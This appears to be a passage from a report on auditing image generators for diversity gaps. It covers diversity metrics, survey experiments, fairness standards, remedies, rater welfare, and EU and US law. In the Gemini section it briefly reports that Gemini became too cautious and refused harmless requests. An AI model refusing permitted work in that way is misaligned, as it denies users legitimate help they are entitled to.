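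Comparing versions of a model gives weaker evidence. Between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, the developers replaced the text encoder, which reads the prompt, and loosened a filter on the training images. The average ΔE for the 93 identities rose only from 8.17 to 8.37, so replacing the text encoder seems to have had little effect on the variety of skin tones. The large drop came with version XL, but that version also had a second text encoder, about three times as many parameters, a new component for image detail and changes to the training procedure. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost the rarer skin tones in its training data, but leave that question for future work.

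Researchers have only partly tested whether the encoder used to measure diversity causes the measured differences between groups. Mucher and colleagues used two encoders, which is better than one. In the AlDahoul audit, the gap narrowed after fine-tuning, and this counts against the simplest kinds of encoder bias.

Guidance would be the easiest explanation to test, because it only requires changing a setting and regenerating the images. None of the four audits reports doing this. AlDahoul and colleagues kept guidance at 5 throughout, and Wilson and colleagues used each model's default settings.

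## Deciding which differences are unfair and what to do about them

A diversity gap is a measurement, and it takes an argument to get from there to a complaint of unfairness. Critics of image generators seldom write the argument out, but it has four premises:

1. The model depicts one group with less variety than another.
2. The missing variety is in features that matter.
3. Its absence harms or wrongs someone.
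4. The developer could reasonably have avoided it.

Reference photographs, a second encoder and a well-planned sample help to establish that a gap in diversity between groups is real, but they don't show that it matters, that it hurts anyone or that the developer could have closed it. Anyone who rejects one of these three claims can accept the auditor's numbers and still deny that the model is unfair.

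Much of the argument holds even if the images are equally diverse across groups. A model that drew the members of every group as near copies of one person would treat the groups equally but could still harm all of them, so finding no gap in diversity does not show that the images are harmless.

### Which features matter

Whether variation is good depends on what the output is for, and Dhingra adds that one request often has several aims. Someone who asks a chatbot how to manage severe chronic pain needs answers that agree about safe doses but cover a range of treatments. Similarly, an image model given the prompt "a Roman legionary" should draw much the same armour each time but vary the faces, so low variety in the armour is not a fault.

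A reasonable test of whether a difference in some feature matters is whether viewers draw conclusions about a group from that feature. Beards, headscarves and age meet this test, but background blur doesn't. Many viewers take beards and headscarves as signs of religion or politics, and a set in which every woman is 25 suggests that older women don't matter. The answer can also depend on what the pictures are for. Skin tone, for example, matters more in illustrations of rashes for medical students than in a set of cartoon avatars.

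An overall score combines these features, so the auditor has to break it down by feature before judging whether a gap is unfair. If the gap comes mostly from camera angle, few people would call it unfair, though the developer may still want to fix it.

### Whether uniform pictures change beliefs

The most direct evidence of harm comes from AlDahoul and colleagues, who ran four preregistered survey experiments, recording their plan before collecting the data. Two of the experiments concern homogenization. In one, participants looked at six pictures of Middle Eastern men, described each man's age, skin tone and facial hair, and then estimated the percentage of Middle Eastern men who have beards. Some participants saw pictures from the standard Stable Diffusion XL, in which all six men had beards. Others saw pictures from the version fine-tuned on Flickr portraits, in which the men's facial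 hair varied.

The experiment on women had the same design, with head covers in place of beards. All six women in the standard pictures wore a head cover, compared with three of the six in the more varied set.

The participants lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. The researchers calculated that they needed 135 people to detect a medium-sized effect, and they put each question to another 135 people who saw no pictures. Compared with this baseline, the uniform pictures raised the estimates for both beards and head covers, and the varied pictures lowered them. Telling participants that the pictures came from AI rather than from an artist made no significant difference.

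These results have several limits:

- **No true rates.** AlDahoul and colleagues treat a higher estimate as more biased, but they don't say how many Middle Eastern men have beards or how many women cover their heads. If well over half of the women do, a set with three uncovered heads out of six could have moved people away from the truth.
- **No averages.** The paper shows the answers as box plots without stating the means, so it is hard to judge how far the estimates moved.
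- **An immediate test.** Participants answered straight after describing the facial hair or head cover in six pictures, and some may have taken the pictures as a hint. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted a week.

Another problem is that the two sets of men differed both in how uniform they were and in how many had beards. Six clean-shaven men would be just as uniform as six bearded ones, but would presumably have lowered the estimates. The experiments therefore show that people generalize from the traits they see, which is a good reason to worry about stereotyped pictures, but they don't show that low variety has an effect of its own. To test that, researchers could keep the number of beards the same in both sets and make the men in one set more varied in other ways.

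### Implicit bias

People's stated estimates could change while their automatic associations stay the same, or the reverse. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) tested automatic associations in three studies with 1,881 participants, who believed they were evaluating a new image generator. Most of them chose occupations such as physicist and nurse from a menu and saw four pictures for each. The researchers controlled how many showed women. Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people sort words when "men" shares a key with words like "genius" than when "women" does. A score of 0 means no association, and a positive score means a stronger association of brilliance with men than with women.

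| People in the pictures | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only neutral objects | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All fit the gender stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three in four fit it | 0.15 | – | – |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not increase the bias. Sim and colleagues suggest that brief exposure may not be enough to strengthen an already strong association. Pictures that contradicted the stereotype reduced the bias significantly in the first study. In the second, the reduction was significant only when compared with people who had seen no pictures, and in the third there was no reduction. Combining the three comparisons against pictures of neutral objects gives a reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.23, so the true effect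 is probably small and may be zero. The pictures did not change participants' stated beliefs about gender and brilliance.

This experiment varied representation, meaning how often women and men appeared in each job, so it bears only indirectly on variety within a group. Still, if twelve sets of stereotyped pictures have no measurable effect on an association, an auditor shouldn't assume that a diversity gap of 20% does.

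AlDahoul and colleagues also suggest that repetitive portrayals could alienate members of the group or lower their self-esteem. That is plausible, but their experiments didn't measure it. So far, the evidence supports the more modest claim that a few pictures can change what people say about a group a minute later.

### Disrespect, whatever the effects

Some people would object to the pictures even if experiments found no harmful effects. In "Objectification" (1995), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists several ways of treating a person as a thing, including fungibility, or treating someone as interchangeable with others of the same type. A model that generates the same face for every request for a Middle Eastern man seems to present a whole group as interchangeable.

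In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that whether an act demeans people depends on what it means in its social context, including the history of the group, and not on anyone's intentions or on the consequences. A developer who releases a model that draws one group as copies of a single type could then demean real members of that group without meaning to. This offers a reply to the objection that nobody is disrespected because the men in the pictures don't exist and Stable Diffusion has no attitude towards anyone.

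If this is right, the same diversity score can be objectionable for one group and harmless for another, depending on how people have portrayed each group in the past, which the score doesn't measure. Western artists and film-makers, for example, have long portrayed Middle Eastern men as a single type, while few people have portrayed Norwegians that way.

The claim that uniform pictures are disrespectful needs a different kind of support from the claim that they cause harm. An experiment could show that the pictures don't change beliefs, but no experiment could show that they aren't demeaning. To judge whether they are, the auditor has to rely on argument and on how members of the group react to them, and those members may well disagree with one another. It helps to state in the write-up which claim the audit is making, because critics often switch to disrespect when the evidence of harm turns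 out to be weak.

### Four standards

People who agree that a gap matters can still disagree about what would count as fixing it. The main candidates are equal scores for all groups, the variety found in each real population, a minimum score for every group, and the variety users want.

Suppose that a model's portraits of group A have a Vendi Score of 8 and its portraits of group B have a score of 2. An equal number of photographs, scored in the same way, gives 10 for group A and 4 for group B. The table shows how three possible changes to the model would fare. (The minimum of 3 is arbitrary.)

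| Change | Score for A | Score for B | Equal scores | Share of the photographs' variety | Minimum of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | Not met | 80% and 50% | B falls short |
| Reduce A to 2 | 2 | 2 | Met | 20% and 50% | Both fall short |
| Raise B to 4 | 8 | 4 | Not met | 80% and 100% | Met |
| Raise B to 8 | 8 | 8 | Met | 80% and 200% | Met |

Requiring equal scores is the easiest standard to check because it needs no photographs. Strangely, though, group B's portraits would still fail it here if they were as varied as photographs of that group. The scores would be equal only if group A's portraits became as repetitive as group B's, or if group B's became twice as varied as the photographs, perhaps through added hair colours that are rare in that group.

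Matching the real population avoids this, but it raises the question of which population to match. "Korean" could mean people in South Korea or everyone of Korean descent. Matching also carries over the effects of any limits on real people's choices. Photographs taken on the streets of Tehran will show many headscarves partly because Iranian law requires them, and it isn't obvious that a generator should reproduce that effect.

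Setting a minimum diversity score for every group focuses attention on the group with the least variety, where any harm is likely to be worst. But a fixed number means little, because a Vendi Score depends on the encoder and the number of images. A minimum also permits large gaps above it. If the minimum were 3, groups scoring 3 and 10 would both pass.

### What users want

Sim and colleagues asked the American participants in their third study how an image generator should show women and men in different occupations. Real proportions were the most popular choice (44%), followed by equal numbers (32.4%). Another 18.3% said it didn't matter, and 4% wanted pictures that counter inequality by showing more women than there really are. Only 1.3% wanted exaggerated differences.

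No single policy had majority support, and women's preferences varied with the pictures they had just seen. Women who had seen only pictures of objects mostly chose real proportions, while those who had seen gender-balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures mostly chose equal numbers. Men's answers didn't shift. If a model's pictures can change what some users want from it, a developer can't treat those preferences as an independent standard.

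The standard would also let a majority decide how a model portrays a minority. Most users have never met a Bangladeshi farmer and might be content with images that show only one type. Preferences are more useful for deciding which features should vary for a particular purpose. For example, an illustrator drawing the same character in forty panels wants the face to stay the same.

For *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), interviewers asked 17 people what they pictured for several prompts before showing them any results, so that the images wouldn't influence their expectations. The interviewers revealed only at the end that the images came from AI. Seventeen volunteers, recruited partly through Reddit, are enough to find out what kinds of things people notice, but not how common each view is.

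For most audits, the best choice is to score each group against its own photographs and also report the plain ratio between the groups. The auditor sets a minimum share in advance, such as 70%. In the example, group A meets the minimum at 80%, group B falls short at 50%, and the plain ratio is 4. The auditor also treats any score far above 100% as a sign of possible errors.

### Populations that differ

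The real-population standard matters most where groups differ in how much their members visibly vary. Skin colour is the best-studied case. For most genes, roughly 85% of human variation lies within local populations, but Relethford (2002) found that only 9% of the variation in skin colour does, while 88% lies between large regions of the world.

This doesn't excuse a model that draws all Black people in one shade. In an earlier comparison of 98 samples of men from eight regions, Relethford (2000) found that skin colour varied more, on average, within sub-Saharan African populations than within those of any other region. The prompt "Black" also covers many populations outside Africa, which should widen the range further.

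Hair and eye colour have the opposite pattern, with the widest range among people of European descent. Which group should look more varied therefore depends on the attribute, which is another reason to judge attributes separately. It is reasonable for a model to generate Koreans with less varied natural hair colour than Norwegians, but not with less varied ages.

### Levelling down

Making both groups score 2 is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off, with no gain for anyone. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many methods for making algorithms fair do this in practice, because they enforce equal performance regardless of how the system achieves it. They propose setting minimum rates of performance for every group instead, so that developers have to improve performance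 for the worst-served groups.

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect. Egalitarians can answer that it would still be much worse overall. For image generators, that answer rules out reducing group A to 2, but it leaves open whether equality has value in itself.

Group B might gain in one way. If viewers see varied pictures of White people next to uniform pictures of Middle Eastern people, the contrast itself may lead them to see only White people as individuals, and removing it could help a little. AlDahoul and colleagues couldn't have detected this effect, because each participant in their homogenization experiments saw pictures of only one group. Even if the effect is real, making the pictures of group B more varied would achieve more.

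Developers can also level down by accident. If they train a model to reduce the difference between the two scores, it may lose variety in group A because that is easier than adding variety to group B. Training the model to raise the lowest score is safer, because cutting group A from 8 to 2 would leave the lowest score at 2, while raising group B from 2 to 4 would double it. Developers can also require that no group's score fall.

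### Varied and still demeaning

A set of pictures can score well for variety and still be demeaning, as in the earlier example of a hundred varied men who all carry guns. Alvero and colleagues found a real problem that lies in the average and not in the spread. They scored their generated faces with three automated measures of attractiveness, and faces from prompts naming Nigerians ranked last on all three, even though no prompt mentioned looks. On one measure, White faces scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than Black faces among generated images, compared with 0.23 among photographs. A biased measure could explain a constant difference, but not why it was larger in the generated images. (The measures learned from human ratings, so they reflect the tastes of the raters and not some fact about beauty.)

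The same researchers also ran a simulated hiring task with 570 Americans to test whether generated faces affect real people. Participants who had seen AI-generated faces that human raters found highly attractive later rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and put fewer of them forward for interviews. Retouched photographs had no such effect. This is stronger evidence of harm than any yet found for low variety, and a diversity audit would not have detected the effect.

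### Training on more varied pictures

Whether a developer could reasonably have avoided a gap depends on how much the remedies cost and what problems they cause. The most thorough remedy is to train on more varied pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues made every racial group's faces more varied by fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of extra parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. This was inexpensive, partly because they went through the portraits only three times. A company like Stability AI could therefore have avoided at least part of the gap in Stable Diffusion XL.

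Besides computing power, the method requires someone to find and label thousands of photographs of each group, ideally from people who agreed to this use. The new photographs will have limited variety too, since people who post portraits on Flickr, for example, aren't a random sample of any group. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside auditors and ordinary customers of commercial services usually don't have.

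### Guidance that rewards variety

A developer can instead leave the model as it is and change how it generates pictures. Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, used the Vendi Score itself to steer a diffusion model. At every fifth step, their program estimates what the finished picture $\hat x$ will look like and adjusts the direction in which the model is moving:

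$$\nabla\log p(x\mid\text{prompt})+\alpha\nabla VS(\hat x,\text{earlier images})-\beta\nabla VS(\hat x,\text{real photographs})$$

The first term moves the picture towards the prompt, as in the ordinary process. The second makes it differ from the pictures the model has already generated. The third keeps it close to a few real photographs, because a picture unlike them would raise their joint score. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each adjustment.

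Askari Hemmat and colleagues tested the method by generating images of everyday objects, such as cars and cooking pots, "in Africa", "in Europe" and other regions, and comparing them with photographs taken by residents of each region. They guided the generation with two real photographs per object. Besides recall, they report precision (the share of generated images that resemble the reference photographs) and F1, which combines precision and recall.

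| Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in the worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.364 | 0.322 |
| Differ from earlier images | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.399 | 0.356 |
| Stay near real photographs | 0.431 | 0.464 | 0.446 | 0.427 |
| Both | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.455 | 0.444 |

The full method raised recall by 46% without lowering precision, and reduced the difference between the average and the worst region from 0.042 to 0.011. However, about 90% of the improvement in F1 came from staying near real photographs, and rewarding variety added little. Results were similar with a second set of photographs, where F1 rose from 0.448 to 0.492 using the photographs alone and to 0.497 when the method also rewarded variety.

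Africa was the region with the lowest F1. Without guidance, pictures of objects in Africa were varied but unrealistic, with above-average recall (0.395 against 0.337) but a precision of only 0.273. An audit using the Vendi Score alone could have rated these pictures as better than most. The full method raised precision to 0.417 and recall to 0.476.

The method might not work as well on people as it does on cars. Using two portraits to guide every picture of "a Korean woman" would raise a privacy problem, because the portraits would show two real women whose features might turn up in the results. The choice of those two women would also matter a great deal.

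### Rewriting the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add details to the prompt, by hand or with a language model, which works even on closed services where users can't change the image model itself. For example, a language model could rewrite "a Middle Eastern man" to describe a clean-shaven man of sixty in a raincoat for one image and a teenager with glasses for the next.

*What does an AI-generated “cancer survivor” look like?* points out that leaving the fix to users means they first have to notice the problem and then spend time on it. Adding one detail to a prompt may also fix only that detail. Asking for an "African American cancer survivor" could add racial variety and still produce young, attractive, smiling women every time. The paper favours a principle called "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", which means that the pictures should cover the range of possibilities for anything a prompt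 leaves open.

A rewriter that follows this principle has to identify what the prompt leaves unspecified. AlDahoul and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether a prompt for a profession already specified a race or gender, and to add a random one if it didn't. This balanced the groups well, but the added words address only representation. To increase variety within a group, the rewriter has to add ages, hairstyles, clothes and settings, and its choices may reflect its own stereotypes.

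### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after users shared results that included female popes and racially diverse Vikings and Nazi-era German soldiers. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where it clearly shouldn't. It also admitted that Gemini had become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests.

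Critics mostly complained about historical accuracy, but the images of soldiers were also insulting to the people they were meant to include, because a picture of a Black man in Nazi uniform puts a member of a persecuted group among its persecutors. The episode concerned representation, since Gemini was adding groups rather than varying the people within one. The narrower lesson for variety within a group is that a model can vary features the prompt doesn't fix, such as the age, build, expression and rank of German soldiers in 1943.

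Friedrich and colleagues built their benchmark, DivBench, to catch both this mistake and its opposite. Of its 60 prompts, 20 leave gender and race open (for example, "farmer"), 20 specify gender and 20 specify race. They generated 100 images for each prompt. Most models rarely added groups that the prompt excluded, but they often left out groups that it allowed. Adobe's Firefly included the widest range of people but made more inappropriate additions than the others.

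They then tried three remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering each picture towards a random gender and race increased the range of people but also altered the pictures of popes. In the other two, a language model (Llama 3) first identified which attributes a prompt left open, by majority vote over several attempts. Rewriting the prompt based on its answers was best at both including the groups that belonged and excluding those that didn't. Using the answers to steer the image model came second.

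Checking the context first solves much of the problem, provided that someone has decided what the context rules out, which can be contentious. DivBench's prompts with a fixed race include "Olympic medal winner" and "Roman legionary", although Rome recruited soldiers from North Africa and Syria as well as Europe. DivBench also counts only gender and race labels, so a model could get a perfect result while drawing the same African farmer every time.

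### When the score becomes the target

Once developers start optimizing a diversity score, it becomes a worse measure of what the auditor cares about. Askari Hemmat and colleagues saw this when they rewarded differences from earlier images without using real photographs. The images became more varied, but partly because they had unrealistic shapes and colours and extreme changes of style, such as black-and-white or film-style photos. They also matched their prompts less well, scoring 0.180 on a CLIP-based measure, down from 0.242.

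The Vendi Score is easy to game in this way. Suppose a model produces 50 portraits of the same man with similar backgrounds, and every pair has a similarity of 0.9. The score is 2.0. If the developer varies the backgrounds, lighting and film grain until the similarity of every pair falls to 0.6, the score rises to 9.0, although all 50 portraits still show the same man. This can happen unintentionally, because an optimizer will find whichever change raises the score most easily, and changing a background is often easier than generating a new face.

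Cropping to the face before scoring removes the background but not the lighting or film grain. Using real photographs as a constraint penalizes unrealistic changes. It also helps to judge the result with a measure that the developer didn't optimize, as Askari Hemmat and colleagues did by reporting precision and recall instead of the Vendi Score. An auditor checking a model after such a fix should use a different encoder and new prompts, and ask raters to count hairstyles, ages and face shapes. If the score has quadrupled but the raters still count only two kinds of face, the fix has raised the score but done little to make the faces more varied.

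## Carrying out an audit responsibly and lawfully

An audit of generated images raises ethical problems even though the people in the images don't exist and have no privacy to invade. The reference photographs show real people, human raters have to look at the images, and the findings describe real groups. The auditor's duties to all of them begin before the model generates anything.

### Who commissions the audit and who chooses the groups

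Whoever pays for an audit has some influence over which models and groups it covers and whether the results are published. The funder might want to hide a bad result if it developed the model, or publicise one if it competes with the developer. The auditor and the funder should therefore agree in writing, before the work starts, that the funder may correct factual errors but may not block publication.

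In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues studied the ethical problems of auditing by carrying out an audit. They used 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities to test programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai that detect faces and estimate traits such as gender and age. They chose these companies because their programs covered the widest range of tasks. Four of the six researchers worked at Google, which was not among the companies tested. This possible conflict of interest doesn't make the results wrong, but readers can take it into account only because the paper lists each researcher's employer.

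Earlier audits had examined how well Microsoft and Amazon estimated gender. In the new test, their accuracy on gender differed by at most 0.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-served of four groups (darker- and lighter-skinned men and women). For Clarifai, which those audits had not covered, the difference was 19.1 points. On age, Microsoft and Amazon both had differences of about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the problems that auditors publish. Three companies are too few to establish this, and age is harder to estimate than gender. If they are right, the choice of groups in an audit matters, because a developer may improve its pictures of those groups and leave the others as they were.

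People from the groups being audited should help design the audit. They can say whether they would use a label themselves, which features ought to vary and which pictures they find demeaning. Their advice is most useful before the auditor fixes the prompts. Advisers can't speak for a whole group, so it helps to recruit several of different ages and backgrounds and to record where they disagree. Some may object to sorting people by race at all, and the write-up should include that view. Raji and colleagues warn that efforts to include underrepresented people can turn into tokenism or exploitation. Paying the advisers, and changing the plan when they give good reasons, makes this less likely.

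An audit of outputs alone can also miss decisions the developer made earlier. The programs in *Saving Face* could recognise celebrities by name, so Raji and colleagues looked at which celebrities each program covered. White people made up about 75% of Clarifai's list and 37% of Microsoft's. The accuracy test would not have revealed this, because it used equal numbers of people from each group. If the developer of an image generator cooperates, the auditor can ask how many training photographs show each group and how the captions describe them.

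### Finding photographs with consent

Checking an encoder requires photographs of real people from every group, and the cheapest source is the internet. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from Flickr photographs whose licences allowed reuse. Raji and colleagues point out that neither the people who uploaded the photographs nor the people in them had agreed to their use in a face recognition dataset.

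Balancing the groups puts more of the burden on minorities. If a website has 10,000 portraits of group A and 1,000 of group B, an auditor who takes 500 of each uses 5% of group A's portraits and 50% of group B's. In the celebrity audit, the researchers reported that a photograph of a Black person was twice as likely to be included as one of a White person. They had no practical way to ask the celebrities for consent. Letting people opt out wouldn't have helped much, because most would never learn that they were in the dataset, and each removal would change the test.

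Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in 2025 as an alternative. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compares it with 27 earlier datasets. Most of those came from the internet, their creators had withdrawn seven, and only four mentioned consent. Even consent may not cover an auditor's intended use. The creators of Dollar Street, which Hall and colleagues used as a second set of reference photographs, explained how they obtained consent but did not list AI development as a purpose.

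The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony collected the photographs in its dataset. Sony assessed ten data vendors, ran trials with six and hired four. The vendors recruited adults, who signed consent forms, submitted photographs and described their own ancestry, pronouns, age, skin tone and hair. Sony required that each person be paid at least the minimum wage in their country. It also anonymized any bystanders in the photographs. The dataset contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people.

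FHIBE suits the encoder checks well because its labels are self-described and it has about six photographs of each main subject, so an auditor can test how well an encoder tells individuals apart in each group.

FHIBE also has clear limits. Participants had to pass a short English test, and Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, presumably because of those states' privacy laws. The dataset is therefore a poor sample of Chinese people, and it leaves out the two states with the most Hispanic residents. Sony aimed for equal numbers across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too many young people and too many people of African and Asian ancestry. Even an equal split would give only about 40 people per combination, so many estimates will be imprecise. The photographs show people in everyday scenes rather than plain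 portraits, although Sony also supplies cropped faces.

Consent doesn't remove the risk to the people in FHIBE's photographs. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that Sony can't guarantee the participants' anonymity, because the photographs are public. The terms of use forbid trying to identify anyone. They also forbid training models on the photographs, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias, so a developer should read them closely before fine-tuning a generator on FHIBE. The dataset's creators found building it challenging and expensive, according to Nature Asia, so few auditors could build their own version.

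### Reuse of classifiers and the welfare of raters

A classifier that sorts generated faces by race will also sort photographs of real people, so a police force or an employer could use it to do so. Raji and colleagues add that an audit can make a harmful task look normal. Gender classification, for example, can harm people even when its guesses are correct, so making it equally accurate for everyone isn't necessarily progress.

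An auditor can avoid building a classifier by naming the groups in the prompts and having raters check a sample. If the audit needs a classifier, using an existing one is safer than training and releasing a better one. The auditor can still publish the labels for the generated images so that others can check the scores. Using a commercial service to label images also requires care. Mucher and colleagues had Gemini label their generated faces, which raises little concern, but an auditor who did the same with reference photographs would be giving another company pictures of real people who may have agreed only to the auditor's use.

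Raters may have to look at many sexualised or insulting pictures, like those Ghosh and Caliskan got when they asked a model for pictures of Venezuelan women. Recruiting raters from every group improves the judgements, but it exposes people to pictures that demean their own group. The auditor should warn raters in advance, blur flagged images until a rater chooses to see them, and let anyone skip an image or stop without losing pay. Filtering out the worst images first reduces the exposure further, but the auditor still has to log the removals by group.

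Only some of Sony's safeguards for FHIBE work for generated images. Sony told vendors to exclude violent and sexual content, had annotators flag anything that got through, and compared the photographs with a database of known child abuse images. An auditor can't rely on that last check for generated images, because the database won't contain images that a model has just made. Every prompt should therefore specify adults.

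### European law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of sensitive personal data, including data about racial or ethnic origin. This makes it harder to test for bias, since checking whether a system treats ethnic groups differently usually requires knowing people's ethnicity. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses this conflict. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception, in Article 10(5), but only for developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. An ordinary image generator isn't normally classed as high-risk.

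In 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader exception in a new Article 4a. It has been in force since 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The exception now also covers providers (roughly, developers) of other AI systems and models, and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work).

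They may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary to detect or correct a bias that is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
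- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

It is unclear whether a diversity gap would qualify. The regulation's example is a tool that scores applications for public permits, where bias can stop people from getting a service. Uniform portraits might affect dignity or equality, which are fundamental rights, but there is much less evidence that they cause harm. Article 4a also permits bias testing of these other systems but does not require it.

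Article 4a's conditions are poorly suited to independent auditing. A developer that relied on the article could not pass its photographs to an outside auditor, and nobody could recheck the result once the photographs were deleted. An outside auditor might not count as a provider or deployer. Explicit consent, a separate basis for using sensitive data under the GDPR, usually suits reference photographs better.

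These rules mostly don't apply to images of fictional people. A guide to the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* gives the GDPR's definition of personal data as information about an identified or identifiable natural person. The label "perceived as Black" on an image of a fictional person doesn't meet that definition, but it could if the prompt named a real person or the model reproduced a recognisable training photograph. Raters are real people, so an auditor who records their ethnicity to compare their judgements is handling sensitive data.

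The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. This exemption could cover a race classifier built for a university audit, but not the same classifier once someone sells it. The GDPR applies in both cases. The Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets.

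The rules may change again. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that this use of sensitive data stay strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. A second Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR itself, was still in the legislative process in July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Auditors should check whether it has since passed.

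### American law and the case for investigating

In the United States, the main legal worry is racial classification by public bodies. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions and called racial balancing, or adjusting numbers to mirror a population, "patently unconstitutional". A public school that audits an image generator may have to sort the images by race, which could look like racial classification.

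Mucher and colleagues argue that the Constitution allows auditors to classify people by race, because it restricts only classifications used to distribute benefits or burdens. In their view, Harvard injured applicants' dignity by reducing them to their race when it allocated places. Auditors classify people to gather information, and nobody gains or loses a place. They point out that American law already accepts tests for discrimination in housing and employment, such as sending similar applicants of different races to the same landlord. New York City's Local Law 144 even requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools.

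They defend proxy prompts in a similar way. According to federal guidance from 2016, hostility to "ethnic" names can be evidence of job discrimination. They also cite *Simms v. First Gibraltar Bank* (1996) on judging mortgage applicants by neighbourhood, and *Shaw v. Reno* (1993) on voting districts whose bizarre shapes could be explained only by race.

Free speech law also limits what a public body can demand. Mucher and colleagues cite *Stuart v. Loomis* (2014) to warn that making a company meet demographic targets could be compelled speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a court objected to a law that made companies judge whether their content might harm children. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2025), another court declined to block a rule requiring platforms to describe how their algorithms work. Mucher and colleagues conclude that a public buyer can more safely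 require measurements than opinions about harm.

The distinction between investigating and distributing is plausible, and it is stronger for generated images than for housing tests because the audit classifies no real person. But investigation can turn into distribution if, for example, a school district buys only generators that meet a racial target, because the classifications then determine who gets a contract. Mucher and colleagues also see legal risk where classifications determine compliance. Proxy prompts don't avoid racial classification, since Gemini still assigned a race to every image.

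The precedents also offer limited support, because most come from areas where a statute forbids discrimination, and no comparable statute governs how an image model draws people. They show that courts accept this kind of evidence, but they don't establish that producing a uniform set of portraits is illegal. *Shaw v. Reno* is an awkward case to rely on because the disputed district had been drawn to give Black voters a majority, so a critic could cite it against adjusting a model's outputs by race. Private auditors have less reason to worry about this, since the constitutional limit in that case applies to government.

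### The federal order on "woke AI"

In the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the White House tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" counts as a form of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), and the examples include an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Agencies were still applying the order in late 2026, and the Pentagon called compliance mandatory in a memo of 20 October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

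The order covers federal purchases, not private use, and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. It applies directly only to language models. In its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asks agencies to apply the guidance to image generators "where practicable". The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

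Neither document forbids measuring diversity. The memo lets agencies ask vendors for the methods and results of their bias tests, and it does not govern agencies' work on general testing methods. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. The clause took effect on 19 October and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". It reserves the government's right to test language models for bias and requires contractors to report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias in the outputs.

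Acting on an audit carries more legal risk than running one. A vendor that secretly added racial terms to users' prompts could be accused of manipulating representation. If a user asks for Korean women, varying their ages and faces doesn't change the racial mix, so it seems easier to defend, though the order doesn't define "manipulation". The order makes an exception for judgements that users can readily see, which is one more reason to show them the rewritten prompt.

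A separate order requires federal contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". A Maryland judge refused to block it, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*. Measuring images probably falls outside that phrase because it treats no employee or applicant differently, but a contractor should get legal advice.

### What to publish

Publishing the prompts, images and code lets other people check an audit. It also lets the developer train on them, after which the test is no longer a good measure of the model. Raji and colleagues expected this to happen to their own celebrity photographs. Developers may also make the next audit harder. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in 2019, after an audit of that feature, and Kairos, another audited company, put its service behind an expensive paywall.

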